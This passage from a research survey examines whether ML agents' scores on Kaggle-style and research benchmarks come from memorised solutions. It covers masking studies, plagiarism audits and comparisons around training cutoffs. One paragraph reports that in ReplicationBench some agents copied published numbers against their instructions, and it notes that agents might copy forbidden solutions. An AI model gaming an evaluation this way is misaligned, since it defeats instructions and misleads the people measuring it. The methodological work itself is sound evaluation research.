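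The calculation assumes that masking lowers scores on old and new tasks by the same number of points, but it might instead lower them by the same proportion. In the invented example, masking lowers the score on new tasks by a quarter. A quarter of the old-task score of 70 is 17.5 points, so memory would explain only 2.5 of the 20 points lost on old tasks. Choosing old and new tasks on which the agent scores about equally well before masking avoids this problem, because the two calculations then give about the same result.

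The design also needs more data than a single comparison, because its estimate combines the random errors of four medal rates. If each rate had MLEvolve's standard error, the 95% interval for the effect of memory would be ±5.2 points instead of ±3.7. The estimate will also be too low if the model still recognises some of the masked tasks.

That last problem may be unavoidable for Kaggle tasks. An evaluator can rename the columns in the iceberg competition, but an agent has to know that the data are radar images of ships and icebergs, and few other competitions fit that description. Hiding the topic would stop the agent from applying knowledge that a good engineer would use. Better models can presumably recognise a competition from fewer clues, so a disguise that worked on GPT-4o may not work on its successors.

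### When recognition makes the drop smaller

Masking can hurt performance less on memorized tasks than on new ones, as Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* when they damaged the text of programming problems. They used 20 old problems from the practice site LeetCode and 20 that appeared in March 2025, after the release of all five models they tested. They added typos, deleted words or cut off the end of the text, at ten levels of severity.

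At a corruption level of 0.3, where 1 is the maximum, accuracy fell by 5% of its starting value on the old problems and by 49% on the new ones. Above 0.7, the models solved none of the new problems in 900 attempts, but solved old ones 122 times. Four researchers who looked at samples thought nobody could solve a problem corrupted beyond 0.5. All five models solved one old problem from little more than the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ", because they recognised it as a well-known exercise in reversing a number's digits.

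Whether memory makes the drop in performance larger or smaller depends on what the rewrite removes. Bordt and colleagues removed the cues to memory but kept the information needed to solve the problem, so memory made the drop larger. It made the drop smaller for Sendyka and colleagues, who removed that information but left enough cues for the models to fill it in. The MLE-bench rewrites did a little of both, since they cut the metric's formula and kept the column names. The two effects could partly cancel, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding from an unchanged medal rate that memory played no role.

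The old problems were also easier. The five models solved 50% to 66% of them in clean form, against 19% to 45% of the new ones, and simple problems may be easier to guess from fragments. Sendyka and colleagues therefore tried a more direct test. A famous LeetCode problem asks for the combined median of two sorted arrays. They wrote a version that looks much the same but asks for the separate medians of two arrays that need not be sorted. All five models answered the famous problem instead. General skill at repairing damaged text can't explain this, because the text was readable.

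### Renamed variables and outdated answers

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, looked for a similar sign of memory in code. They gave models a program and asked what it would output. Renaming variables and functions doesn't change the output, so it shouldn't affect a model that works through the program. On problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, GPT-4o got 82.9% right with the original names. It got 75.5% with neutral placeholders such as "var1", 68.7% with strings of lookalike characters, and 82.3% with misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that sums.

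The last figure suggests that memory may not explain the whole drop. Misleading names hide the original ones as thoroughly as lookalike strings do, but they hardly reduce GPT-4o's performance. Lookalike strings may cause much of their drop by making the variables hard to tell apart.

Le and colleagues also found evidence of lost knowledge when they had code summarised. Renaming cut GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 on programs with long descriptive names, which often show what the program is for. On LiveCodeBench, where most names are only a letter or two, its score fell by 3 points.

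The study's best evidence for memory came from giving each program new inputs that should produce a different output and counting how often a model gave the old output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it 9, 5 and 3 times. Two other models never did it on LiveCodeBench or did it too rarely to show a pattern, so the effect is small and varies by model. But it is hard to explain without memory, because difficulty reading the code would not lead a model to produce the old output.

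An evaluator could adapt this idea to Kaggle agents by altering a competition so that the published winning method no longer works. For example, if the winners exploited a quirk in the data, the evaluator could remove the quirk and see whether the agent still builds its solution around it. The agent's early attempts would be the most informative, because even an agent that remembers the winning method should eventually drop it if it checks its ideas on held-out data.

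## Comparing agents' code with published solutions

Another way to look for recall is to compare an agent's programs with published solutions. Three research teams have done this for agents on MLE-bench, and none found copied code. The largest comparison, from October 2026, makes substantial copying unlikely for one strong agent. But an agent that remembered a winning idea and wrote its own program around it would pass all three checks.

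### Dolos and the top notebooks

Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos converts each program into tokens, ignoring the names of variables and functions, so renaming them doesn't hide a copy. It then breaks the program into fragments of 23 consecutive tokens and scores a pair of files by the fraction of fragments they share.

The researchers compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 notebooks from the same competition. A similarity score above 60% against any notebook would have triggered a human review, but no submission scored that high.

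They also had GPT-4o mini read the agents' code and logs for signs of other cheating, such as writing predictions by hand. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning runs for handwritten predictions, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

The Dolos result has limits. The top 50 notebooks don't include code that winners published only on GitHub. The agents' instructions also warned that plagiarised submissions would be disqualified, so the low scores may not show how much the agents could have recalled. And 60% is a high threshold, as the most recent audit shows.

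### MLE-STAR's web search and its judge

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts each competition with a web search. It gives a language model the competition's description and asks for four recent models that could win, each with a short code example. The agent writes a simple program around each model, tests the programs on held-out data and merges the best ones. It then disables parts of the merged program to find which matters most, and tries to improve that part.

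MLE-STAR's search is meant to keep the agent from defaulting to older methods. On image classification tasks, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly chose newer designs. On the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench, MLE-STAR's medal rate was 43.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR's rate was 63.6%.

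But the search could also lead the agent to published solutions, which MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing. The search prompt contains the competition's description and doesn't tell the model to avoid Kaggle pages, so the search might well return a winner's post.

To check for copying, Nam and colleagues paired 25 top discussion posts from seven competitions with the agent's final programs, making 75 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the program in each pair as either "Novel" or the "Same" as the post, and it classified every one as "Novel".

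This is weak evidence because the judge was prompted to decide whether the program "just copy and pastes the reference discussion", while the posts typically explain an approach in prose. A program could follow a winner's plan step by step and still count as novel. Nam and colleagues don't report testing the judge on known copies, so it's unclear whether it would ever have answered "Same".

The 75 pairs are also a small sample, because with three runs per competition they would involve only 21 different programs. Even if the judge were perfect and the programs were independent, finding no copies among 21 would be compatible with a copying rate of up to 13%. Those programs came from the Gemini 2.0 Flash version of the agent, so the comparison did not cover the stronger version.

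### Why partial copying can escape detection

The most thorough audit is in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a study from EPFL and Apple. Its agent, Malena, is a single coding session of up to 24 hours with only a few added tools. Using the model GLM 5.2, Malena had a medal rate of 62.5% on 30 MLE-bench competitions, while the best of four more elaborate scaffolds reached 47.1% with the same model and hardware.

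The researchers collected 1,350 human solutions to the 30 competitions and compared them with Malena's code. They used Dolos but replaced its score. By their account, the default score divides the number of shared fragments by the number of different fragments in the two files together:

union-based similarity = shared fragments ÷ fragments found in either file

They used containment instead:

containment = shared fragments ÷ fragments in the smaller file

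Suppose an agent's file has 1,000 fragments, a notebook has 10,000, and they share 600. Together they have 1,000 + 10,000 − 600 = 10,400 different fragments, so union-based similarity is 600 ÷ 10,400, or about 6%, which seems too low to suggest copying. Containment, the share of the agent's fragments that also appear in the notebook, is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%.

Even if the agent had copied all 1,000 of its fragments from the notebook, the union-based score would be only 10%. This score cannot exceed the smaller file's size divided by the larger file's size, so a 60% threshold can detect copying only between files of similar length. Chan and colleagues describe their score only as the fraction of shared fragments. If they used the union-based score, their check would have missed a short script copied entirely from a long notebook.

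Containment has the opposite weakness. Standard code for importing packages and loading data can make up much of a short file, which raises its containment even if the agent copied nothing distinctive. The researchers therefore also measured the longest unbroken match between two files and compared human solutions with each other to see how much overlap is normal.

### What the Malena audit found

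The audit compared all of Malena's saved programs with all 1,350 human solutions, 924,750 pairs in all. The researchers flagged a pair only if both its containment and its longest match were above the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions, and they flagged none.

They also compared the code using embeddings, which can pick up similar content even when the tokens differ. They split each file into overlapping chunks and embedded each one. One measure compares the average embeddings of two files. Another, called Chamfer similarity, matches each chunk with the most similar chunk in the other file and averages the similarities. They compared only pairs from the same competition, with 62,207 pairs between Malena and humans and 33,465 between humans.

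| Measure | Pairs | Median | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Human–human | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Containment | Malena–human | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Average embedding | Human–human | 0.735 | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Average embedding | Malena–human | 0.773 | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Chamfer similarity | Human–human | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
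| Chamfer similarity | Malena–human | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

Malena's containment scores are lower than the human ones at every percentile in the table. The embedding scores are about the same or slightly higher at the median, but lower at the 95th and 99th percentiles, where the researchers expected copies to show up. (They also report a version of Chamfer similarity with a constant subtracted from every score, which cannot affect the comparison.)

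### How much copying the audit could miss

Most of the 924,750 pairs are irrelevant to copying because they consist of Malena's program for one competition and a human solution to another. If both checks used the same files, only about 7% of the pairs come from the same competition.

The containment percentiles would therefore look much the same even if Malena always copied. The number of pairs implies that the audit covered 685 of Malena's programs. If each were a complete copy of a single human solution, that would produce 685 suspicious pairs, or 0.07% of the total, and the 99th percentile would hardly move. The embedding check is better because it leaves out the irrelevant pairs, but 685 copies would still make up only 1.1% of its total. If half of Malena's programs were copies, its 99th percentile could still look normal. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting only the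 highest score for each submission.

The count of flagged pairs is much stronger evidence, since a single copy could have triggered a flag. The containment threshold was also low. A program had to share only 14.3% of its fragments with a longer human solution, although a flag also required an unusually long unbroken match. An agent that pasted in large parts of a remembered notebook would very probably have been flagged.

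The comparison with human pairs is weaker evidence. Kaggle competitors often start from each other's public notebooks, although the researchers describe the human solutions as independently written. In the top 1% of human pairs, at least 45% of the smaller file also appears in the larger one, which is hard to explain without copying. So Malena's lower scores may only mean that it copies less than Kaggle competitors. Copying among humans also raises the flagging thresholds, which makes the test more lenient, although including pairs from different competitions lowers them.

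A cleaner comparison would use solutions that Malena's model could not have seen. For example, an evaluator could run Malena on a new competition and compare its code with the solutions that people publish afterwards. Any overlap would have to come from common habits and shared libraries.

The audit also can only detect copying from solutions in its collection, which has an average of 45 per competition. The collection probably includes the most widely copied code, but it might not include code from an obscure repository.

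### Remembered strategies in new code

None of the three audits would detect a remembered strategy. Code that an agent writes from scratch to implement a winner's idea may share almost no 23-token fragments with the winner's program.

The embedding results fit this possibility but don't establish it. Malena's code shares fewer fragments with human solutions than they share with each other, yet its typical embedding similarity to them is as high or slightly higher. One would expect this pattern if Malena used the usual methods for a task but wrote its own code. It could have learned those methods from writeups about the competition or from general machine-learning texts.

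Malena's work on a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent remembered a published solution. At its first saved checkpoint, the agent already planned to turn each photograph into an embedding, find the closest known whales, and label the photograph as a new whale if none was close enough. It settled on this design within 17 checkpoints and spent the other 63 improving the parts. The agent may have remembered the design from a winning writeup, but an engineer who had worked on face recognition might also start this way, because the approach is common in that field.

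In another competition, on detecting eye disease, Malena used pseudo-labelling, which means predicting labels for the test images and then training on those predictions. It did this with both GLM 5.2 and a second model, Kimi K3, while none of the runs with two other scaffolds did. The researchers call this independent rediscovery, but they also describe pseudo-labelling as borrowed from the Kaggle community, and two models that had read the same writeups could also arrive at it separately. However, Malena also used pseudo-labelling in an unrelated competition about the sentiment of tweets, which suggests that it's part of the models' general repertoire.

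The researchers had a language model label the techniques in some of the agents' programs. An evaluator could label the winners' writeups in the same way and check whether an agent's first plan is closer to the writeup for its own competition than to writeups for similar competitions. A clearly closer match would suggest that the agent remembered the specific competition, since general skill should produce plans that match all of these writeups about equally well.

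### Would a remembered solution need a full session?

The researchers also give an argument that doesn't depend on comparing code. They say that if Malena's models had memorized the solutions, a model should do almost as well writing a program in a single reply as working through a full agent session.

In a setup called Chat, the model gets the task description and a summary of the data and must reply with a complete program, which the scaffold runs. If the program crashes or produces an invalid submission, the scaffold returns the error and the model tries again, but it can't improve a valid submission. In the other setup, the model works in a coding session of up to six hours, where it can explore the data and run tests itself. The strongest models did far better in the coding session.

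The gap is reasonable evidence against one kind of recall, because it suggests that the models usually can't write out a medal-winning program from memory. Chat gives them a fair chance to do so, and even to fix small errors such as a wrong file name.

The argument doesn't work for remembered strategies. A model that recalls the winning idea still has to turn it into code, fit the training into the available memory, find good settings and check the result on held-out data. A coding session helps with all of this, whether the idea came from a writeup or from the model's own analysis. The session should therefore do better in either case, so the gap is only weak evidence about where the idea came from.

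The same applies to the benefit of extra time. With GLM 5.2, a six-hour session won a medal in 36.8% of attempts, while Malena's 24-hour sessions won one in 59.4% on the same 29 competitions. The agent gained a lot from further work, but carrying out a remembered strategy also takes work.

A more informative test would compare the gap between Chat and the full session on old and new competitions. If remembered solutions help, the gap should be smaller on old competitions than on new ones of similar difficulty. The researchers did not run this comparison, but they also tested Malena on NatureBench, whose tasks come from recent scientific papers.

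### Taking away code execution

Chat still runs the model's code, but Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed code execution altogether in *ReplicationBench*. In this benchmark, agents have to reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers, split into 111 tasks. The agent gets the data and the paper with the relevant results removed, and has to compute the missing numbers to within a set tolerance.

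Since these numbers are public, a model might simply remember them. To estimate how often this happens, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer. They call the share of correct guesses the memorization rate. It was below 9% for all seven models they tested, and they concluded that leaked answers were not a concern in their setup. Five of the models, with reasoning turned on for the guesses, compare as follows:

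| Model | Score with code execution | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% |

The guessing scores are low, but so are the full scores. GPT-5's guessing score was about a tenth of its full score, while o3 and o4-mini's were more than half of theirs. If the tasks o3 and o4-mini guessed correctly were also among those they solved with code, they could have earned much of their full scores without any computation.

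However, the guessing score is an imperfect measure of memory. A model may get a number right by estimating it from physics or from other details in the paper, which would make the memorization rate too high. The rate can also be too low, because a model may fail to recall a number when asked directly but recognise it when a calculation produces something close. Ye and colleagues warn that the rate is not a strict upper limit on contamination.

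Removing code execution works well as a test for memorization when the answer is a single number that a model could remember. A Kaggle submission usually contains hundreds or thousands of predictions, so a model that couldn't run code would fail even if it knew exactly how the winners built their solution. On MLE-bench, this test would therefore detect only remembered answers, not remembered methods.

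Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the results in the papers. Some agents then scored at least 15–20% higher because they copied the numbers, often against their instructions and after several failed attempts to compute them. An agent that gets stuck on a Kaggle task and can search the web may similarly copy a published solution.

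## Competitions that opened after the model was trained

A model can't remember the winning solution to a competition that began after it was trained. Testing agents on new competitions therefore rules out remembered strategies, not just the remembered code that code comparison can detect. Agents have generally done worse on new competitions than on old ones. But the new competitions were also harder, and the published comparisons don't show how much of the drop comes from having no solutions to remember. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs could separate the two causes.

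### MLAgentBench

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), one of the first benchmarks for these agents, has 13 tasks, some old and some new. Most come with starter code for a simple model. An agent succeeds if it improves on the starter code's score by at least 10%, and each agent had eight attempts per task.

Five of the tasks use well-known datasets, such as the CIFAR-10 images and Kaggle's introductory competition on house prices. Another four are Kaggle challenges launched between August 2022 and May 2023, which Huang and colleagues chose because the models might not have seen them in training. (The rest are two open research problems and two exercises in making code run faster.) Averaging the success rates within the two groups gives:

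| Model | Five established datasets | Four recent Kaggle challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.0% | 21.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 47.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 32.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude 1.0 | 27.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixtral | 7.5% | 0% |

All seven models did better on the five established datasets than on the four recent challenges. Recall and difficulty could explain this equally well. Spaceship Titanic, one of the established tasks, also dates from 2022, yet Claude 3 Opus succeeded on it every time. It is a beginners' exercise, while the recent challenges were full competitions.

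The success rule also works differently from task to task. The house prices and Spaceship Titanic tasks have no starter model, so success may have required little more than a working program. In a challenge to find aircraft contrails in satellite images, the unmodified starter code has a listed success rate of 40%, so GPT-4's 25% doesn't show that it improved on that code.

The recent challenges were not new to every model either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated from questions about news events that Claude 3 Opus has some knowledge up to August 2023, after all four challenges had launched. The model's successes in that group all came from a 2022 challenge on scoring students' essays. That challenge had been public for about a year by August 2023, so the model may have read about it, or the task may have been easier for it than the other three.

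### Kompete-Bench

*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on Kompete-Bench, which uses Kaggle's own leaderboards. The benchmark contains 15 low-complexity competitions from MLE-bench that still accept late submissions, and 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025.

The first check was whether medals on MLE-bench match medals on Kaggle. Six combinations of agent and model each ran once on each of the 15 old competitions. Their medal rates were 13% to 27% under MLE-bench's grading, but only 7% to 13% on the real Kaggle leaderboards. That works out to 18 medals against 9 in total, and only three runs earned a medal under both.

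The most likely cause of this gap is that MLE-bench often takes its test set from the original training data. An agent's model will tend to do well on data this similar to its training data, whereas Kaggle's test data may come from a different time or place. Memory and difficulty can't easily explain the gap, because both gradings cover the same competitions, and a remembered strategy should help under either. Chance also plays a part, since the agents won six medals on Kaggle that they missed on MLE-bench. The counts are too small to show how much MLE-bench inflates medal rates in general.

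For the comparison of old and recent competitions, Kulibaba and colleagues used the real leaderboards throughout, so altered test sets can't be responsible for the difference. They measured the percentage of human competitors that each agent beat, averaged over three six-hour runs:

| Agent | 15 old competitions | 11 recent competitions |
|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6% | 14.0% |
| ML-Master | 41.2% | 10.4% |
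| MLE-STAR | 37.3% | 7.6% |
| RD-Agent | 35.0% | 6.9% |
| AIDE | 32.5% | 3.1% |

No agent won a medal in any recent competition. This is weak evidence of a decline, since an agent with a true medal rate of 10% would win no medals in 11 competitions about 31% of the time. The percentage of humans beaten is more informative, and it fell by at least 70% for every agent.

Broken submissions explain part of the fall, because they count as beating nobody. KompeteAI never produced a valid submission in four of the 11 recent competitions, compared with one of the 15 old ones. Without those five competitions, its average is 51% on the old ones and 22% on the recent ones. All five agents failed in every run on three of the recent competitions.

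Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. Kulibaba and colleagues describe most of the old competitions as straightforward, and today's agents can use libraries that the original competitors didn't have. In the recent competitions, the humans had nearly the same tools as the agents, possibly including the same language models. Top teams also used outside data and generated synthetic data, which the agents rarely managed to do.

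Memory may have contributed too, but the recent competitions are a poor control for it because some may not be new to the models. All the agents except ML-Master used Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists that model's cutoff as January 2025, so solutions to some of the 2024 competitions would fall within its training period.

KompeteAI can also search Kaggle notebooks and research papers for ideas, although Kulibaba and colleagues blocked material about solutions to the competition it was attempting. If a lack of remembered ideas were the main problem in recent competitions, this search should help more there. Turning it off lowered the score by 2.4 points on recent competitions and 2.6 on old ones, but the relative loss was larger on the recent ones (17% against 5%). The result therefore doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

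### TML-bench

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses four Kaggle competitions on tabular data, chosen to be newer than the models' stated cutoffs. The earliest competition is from late October 2025, and the latest stated cutoff was June 2025. Pinchuk tested ten open-weight models with time limits of 4, 10 or 20 minutes and no internet access. MiniMax-M2.1 had the best overall score in all four competitions.

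If the cutoffs are right, no model had read a solution to any of the four competitions. But Pinchuk tested no older competitions for comparison, so the results don't show how much better the models would have done if they had read solutions. The scores also can't be compared with results from other benchmarks, because they are relative to the other models tested. Within each competition and time limit, the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the scores wouldn't change if new tasks made every model equally worse.

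The tasks also left little room for a good idea to improve the score. In one competition, many models' errors differed by only a few ten-thousandths at the 20-minute limit. The instructions for that limit steered agents towards XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, so they did not have to think of it themselves.

The dates are also somewhat uncertain, because the stated cutoffs cover only pretraining and developers may use newer material when they tune a model afterwards. Five of the ten models, including MiniMax-M2.1, came out in December 2025, after the earliest competition had opened. However, judging by Kaggle's numbering, one of the four competitions opened in January 2026, after all ten models had been released, and MiniMax-M2.1 led there too. Its lead therefore can't depend entirely on exposure to solutions.

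### A first place in a live competition

Entering a competition while it is running is the strongest guarantee against recall, because the winning solution doesn't exist yet. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a first-place finish in March 2026 in a contest to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. Its author directed GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models in four layers, with later layers trained on the predictions of earlier ones.

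So current models can do much of the work on a winning entry without having seen a solution to that competition. The agents on Kompete-Bench won no medals in recent competitions, but they used a much weaker model and worked alone.

The win doesn't show that an agent could have done it without help. The author supplied the overall plan, which follows a playbook by top Kaggle competitors, and could step in at any point. The author also suggests having the models read forum posts and public code on the topic, which in a live competition could include rivals' work. CoMind, an agent built to learn from such public work, has also entered live competitions. The win is also only one success, and there is no record of how the author would have done without the models.

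The contest belonged to Kaggle's Playground series, which is meant for practice and typically uses synthetic data modelled on an older public dataset. Predicting customer departures is a textbook exercise, so the models' training data surely included many solutions to similar problems. What the models learned from those solutions counts as general skill in this comparison, but the familiarity of the problem makes the contest a weak test of how agents handle unfamiliar research.

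### FIRE-Bench's comparison before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can also test for memory with existing tasks by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) did this early on with programming problems and the cutoffs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But scores may also drop after the cutoff because newer tasks are harder, and the same caveat applies to MLE-bench's comparison of medals by competition date.

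*FIRE-Bench*, the benchmark built on published findings, reduces this problem by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. It gives each of 30 tasks three scores from 1 to 3, for how far the agent has to break down the problem, how hard it is to rule out misleading explanations, and how complex the analysis is. A total of 3–4 counts as easy, 5–6 as medium and 7–9 as hard.

The comparison covers two agents that use the same scaffold, one with o4-mini (cutoff June 2024) and one with GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024). The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the agent's claims match the paper with how many of the paper's findings the agent recovered. The number of tasks is in brackets.

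| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5 averaged 44 on the older tasks and 30 on the newer ones, but this gap overstates any effect of memory because a third of the older tasks were easy, compared with one of the 12 newer ones. Averaging the gaps within each difficulty level, weighted by the number of tasks, reduces the older tasks' advantage to 7 points. For o4-mini, the weighted gap is about zero.

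The standard error of these estimates is roughly 7 points for GPT-5 and 4 for o4-mini, judging by how much scores vary between tasks. Remembering published solutions might therefore add nothing to GPT-5's score, or it might add as much as 20 points.

More tasks would reduce the random error but not any remaining difference in difficulty between older and newer tasks. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) makes this point about its own test of GPT-4.1, in which the model succeeded 74.4% of the time for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones. The periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the paper warns that the confidence interval for the gap can't be used to set a limit on the effect of contamination.

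A comparison like this can also fail to detect any exposure. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, then tested eight models whose cutoffs fell within it. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from after the cutoffs, which memory can't explain, so the later questions were probably a little easier. But when they instead blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection of papers, all three models tested did worse on abstracts from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On another set of abstracts, three other models did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

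The models had apparently been trained on some of the papers, but this didn't noticeably help them with questions that had been turned into new problems. FIRE-Bench also turns papers into new problems, so a flat result there would suggest that training on the papers doesn't help much with the task, but it wouldn't show that the models hadn't been trained on them.

### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

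The difficulty problem arises because a single model faces different tasks before and after its cutoff. An evaluator can largely avoid it by giving the same tasks to two models with different cutoffs. Here is an example with invented medal rates:

| | Tasks older than both cutoffs | Tasks between the cutoffs | Tasks newer than both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later model | 65% | 55% | 43% |
| Earlier model | 50% | 30% | 28% |
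| Difference | 15 points | 25 points | 15 points |

Both models could have read solutions to the oldest tasks, so the 15-point difference there estimates how much better the later model is in general. Only the later model could have read solutions to the tasks between the cutoffs. Its lead grows to 25 points on these, and the extra 10 points are an estimate of the effect of memory:

effect of memory = (55 − 30) − (65 − 50) = 10 points

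If the tasks between the cutoffs are harder than the old ones, both models' scores fall and the difficulty cancels out. The newest tasks provide a check, because neither model can remember solutions to them. If the later model still led by 25 points on these tasks, it would probably be better at recent kinds of task, perhaps because it knows newer software. In the example, the lead returns to 15 points, which supports memory as the explanation.

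Difficulty cancels out only if the later model's general advantage is about the same on every group of tasks. If the old tasks are so easy that both models win nearly every medal, the difference between their scores on those tasks will be close to zero, however much better the later model is. The calculation would then count some of the later model's general ability as memory. The estimate could also be too low, because the later model has probably read more about the oldest competitions than the earlier one has.

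It is therefore best to choose two models of similar ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models whose training data could have included a benchmark (exposed) with models whose data could not (unexposed), and tried to adjust for ability statistically. In a set of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed model. In a set of 69, the few unexposed models were old and weak, and on one mathematics benchmark the estimated effect of exposure changed from positive to negative depending on how they averaged it over the questions. They got a stable result, with exposed models doing better, only when they used a benchmark from the middle of the range of training cutoffs and the two groups overlapped in ability.

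FIRE-Bench suits a comparison of two models with different training cutoffs, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini. Nine of its tasks are older than both cutoffs, nine fall between them and 12 are newer than both. But GPT-5's lead over o4-mini varies across tasks with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With nine tasks in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of memory would be about ±17 points. An evaluator would need about 52 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

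Kaggle may not have enough competitions. Chan and colleagues kept only 75 from the platform's whole history, so a year between two models' training cutoffs might yield only a handful of similar quality. Models with cutoffs further apart would allow more tasks but would also differ more in ability. Published papers are a more plentiful source of tasks.

### Uncertain cutoffs

The two-model design also depends on knowing when each model's knowledge ends, and the stated cutoff is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. One version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between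 presidents Biden and Xi that month. It may have guessed, since the visit was already under discussion in October.

Pęzik and colleagues measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. A model can have more than one cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped in February 2023 and again, almost to zero, in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. For gpt-oss-120b, one of the models on TML-bench, accuracy dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help, because its answer is September 2021.

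A model's knowledge of the news may also end at a different date from its knowledge of Kaggle. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff can differ between sources and be much earlier than the stated date, partly because web crawls contain a lot of old material. An evaluator could adapt Pęzik and colleagues' method by asking a model who won each competition and what approach they used.

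Mistakes about cutoffs usually make the effect of memory look smaller. If the earlier model's training data included solutions to some tasks that fall between the two cutoffs, or the later model's data lacked them, the models differ less than the evaluator assumes. A cautious evaluator would use only competitions that launched after the earlier model's release, when its weights were already fixed. The winners' posts should also have appeared several months before the later model's cutoff, so that they had time to enter its training data.

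### How quickly new tasks age

New tasks soon become old enough for later models to have trained on their solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that only 29 of its contest problems, or 20%, were newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff of January 2025. The model did 14.4% better on the older problems, although the direction of the gap varied between contests. The paper recommends using contests from the last three to six months. TML-bench's earliest competition is now more than a year old, so models trained in 2026 may well have read solutions to it.

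Old results remain useful, however. An evaluator can save a model's score on a new competition and later compare it with the score of a newer model that has trained on the solutions. If the earlier model has open weights, the evaluator can also rerun it years later with the same scaffold and hardware as the newer one.

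## Research tasks with the published method removed

A machine-learning paper's code repository usually contains the new method, older methods to compare it with (the baselines), the data, and scoring scripts. An evaluator can delete the new method and ask an agent to beat the baselines. A model trained on the paper or its code could still reproduce the deleted method from memory, so the paper must also be newer than the model.

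When researchers tested GPT-5 this way, it beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs, apparently without having seen the published method. When they then told it the main idea of each missing method, it beat the baseline in none of 5 runs. A model as strong as GPT-5 evidently needs more than the main idea to succeed on such tasks.

### How ResearchGym builds its tasks

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, started with 1,387 highlighted papers from 2025 conferences. They used a language model and simple filters to narrow these to 90, then chose five by hand. The tasks are:

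- teaching an image classifier new classes in stages without it forgetting the old ones (continual learning)
- splitting materials-science text into tokens that keep chemical names intact
- matching images with captions when the queries differ from the training data (cross-modal retrieval)
- finding which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction
- choosing which past experiences a reinforcement-learning system should train on again (experience replay)

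Each task keeps the data, grading scripts and baselines but leaves out the published method. Temporarily restoring each method produced scores close to the published ones, which shows that the tasks are solvable. In a standard run, the agent has up to 12 hours and a $10 budget for the language model, and it can run the grader while it works.

Removing a method cleanly is hard because traces of it are scattered through settings files, shared functions and file names. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to automate the removal with language models, but the models did it poorly, so two of the researchers resolved the unclear cases by hand.

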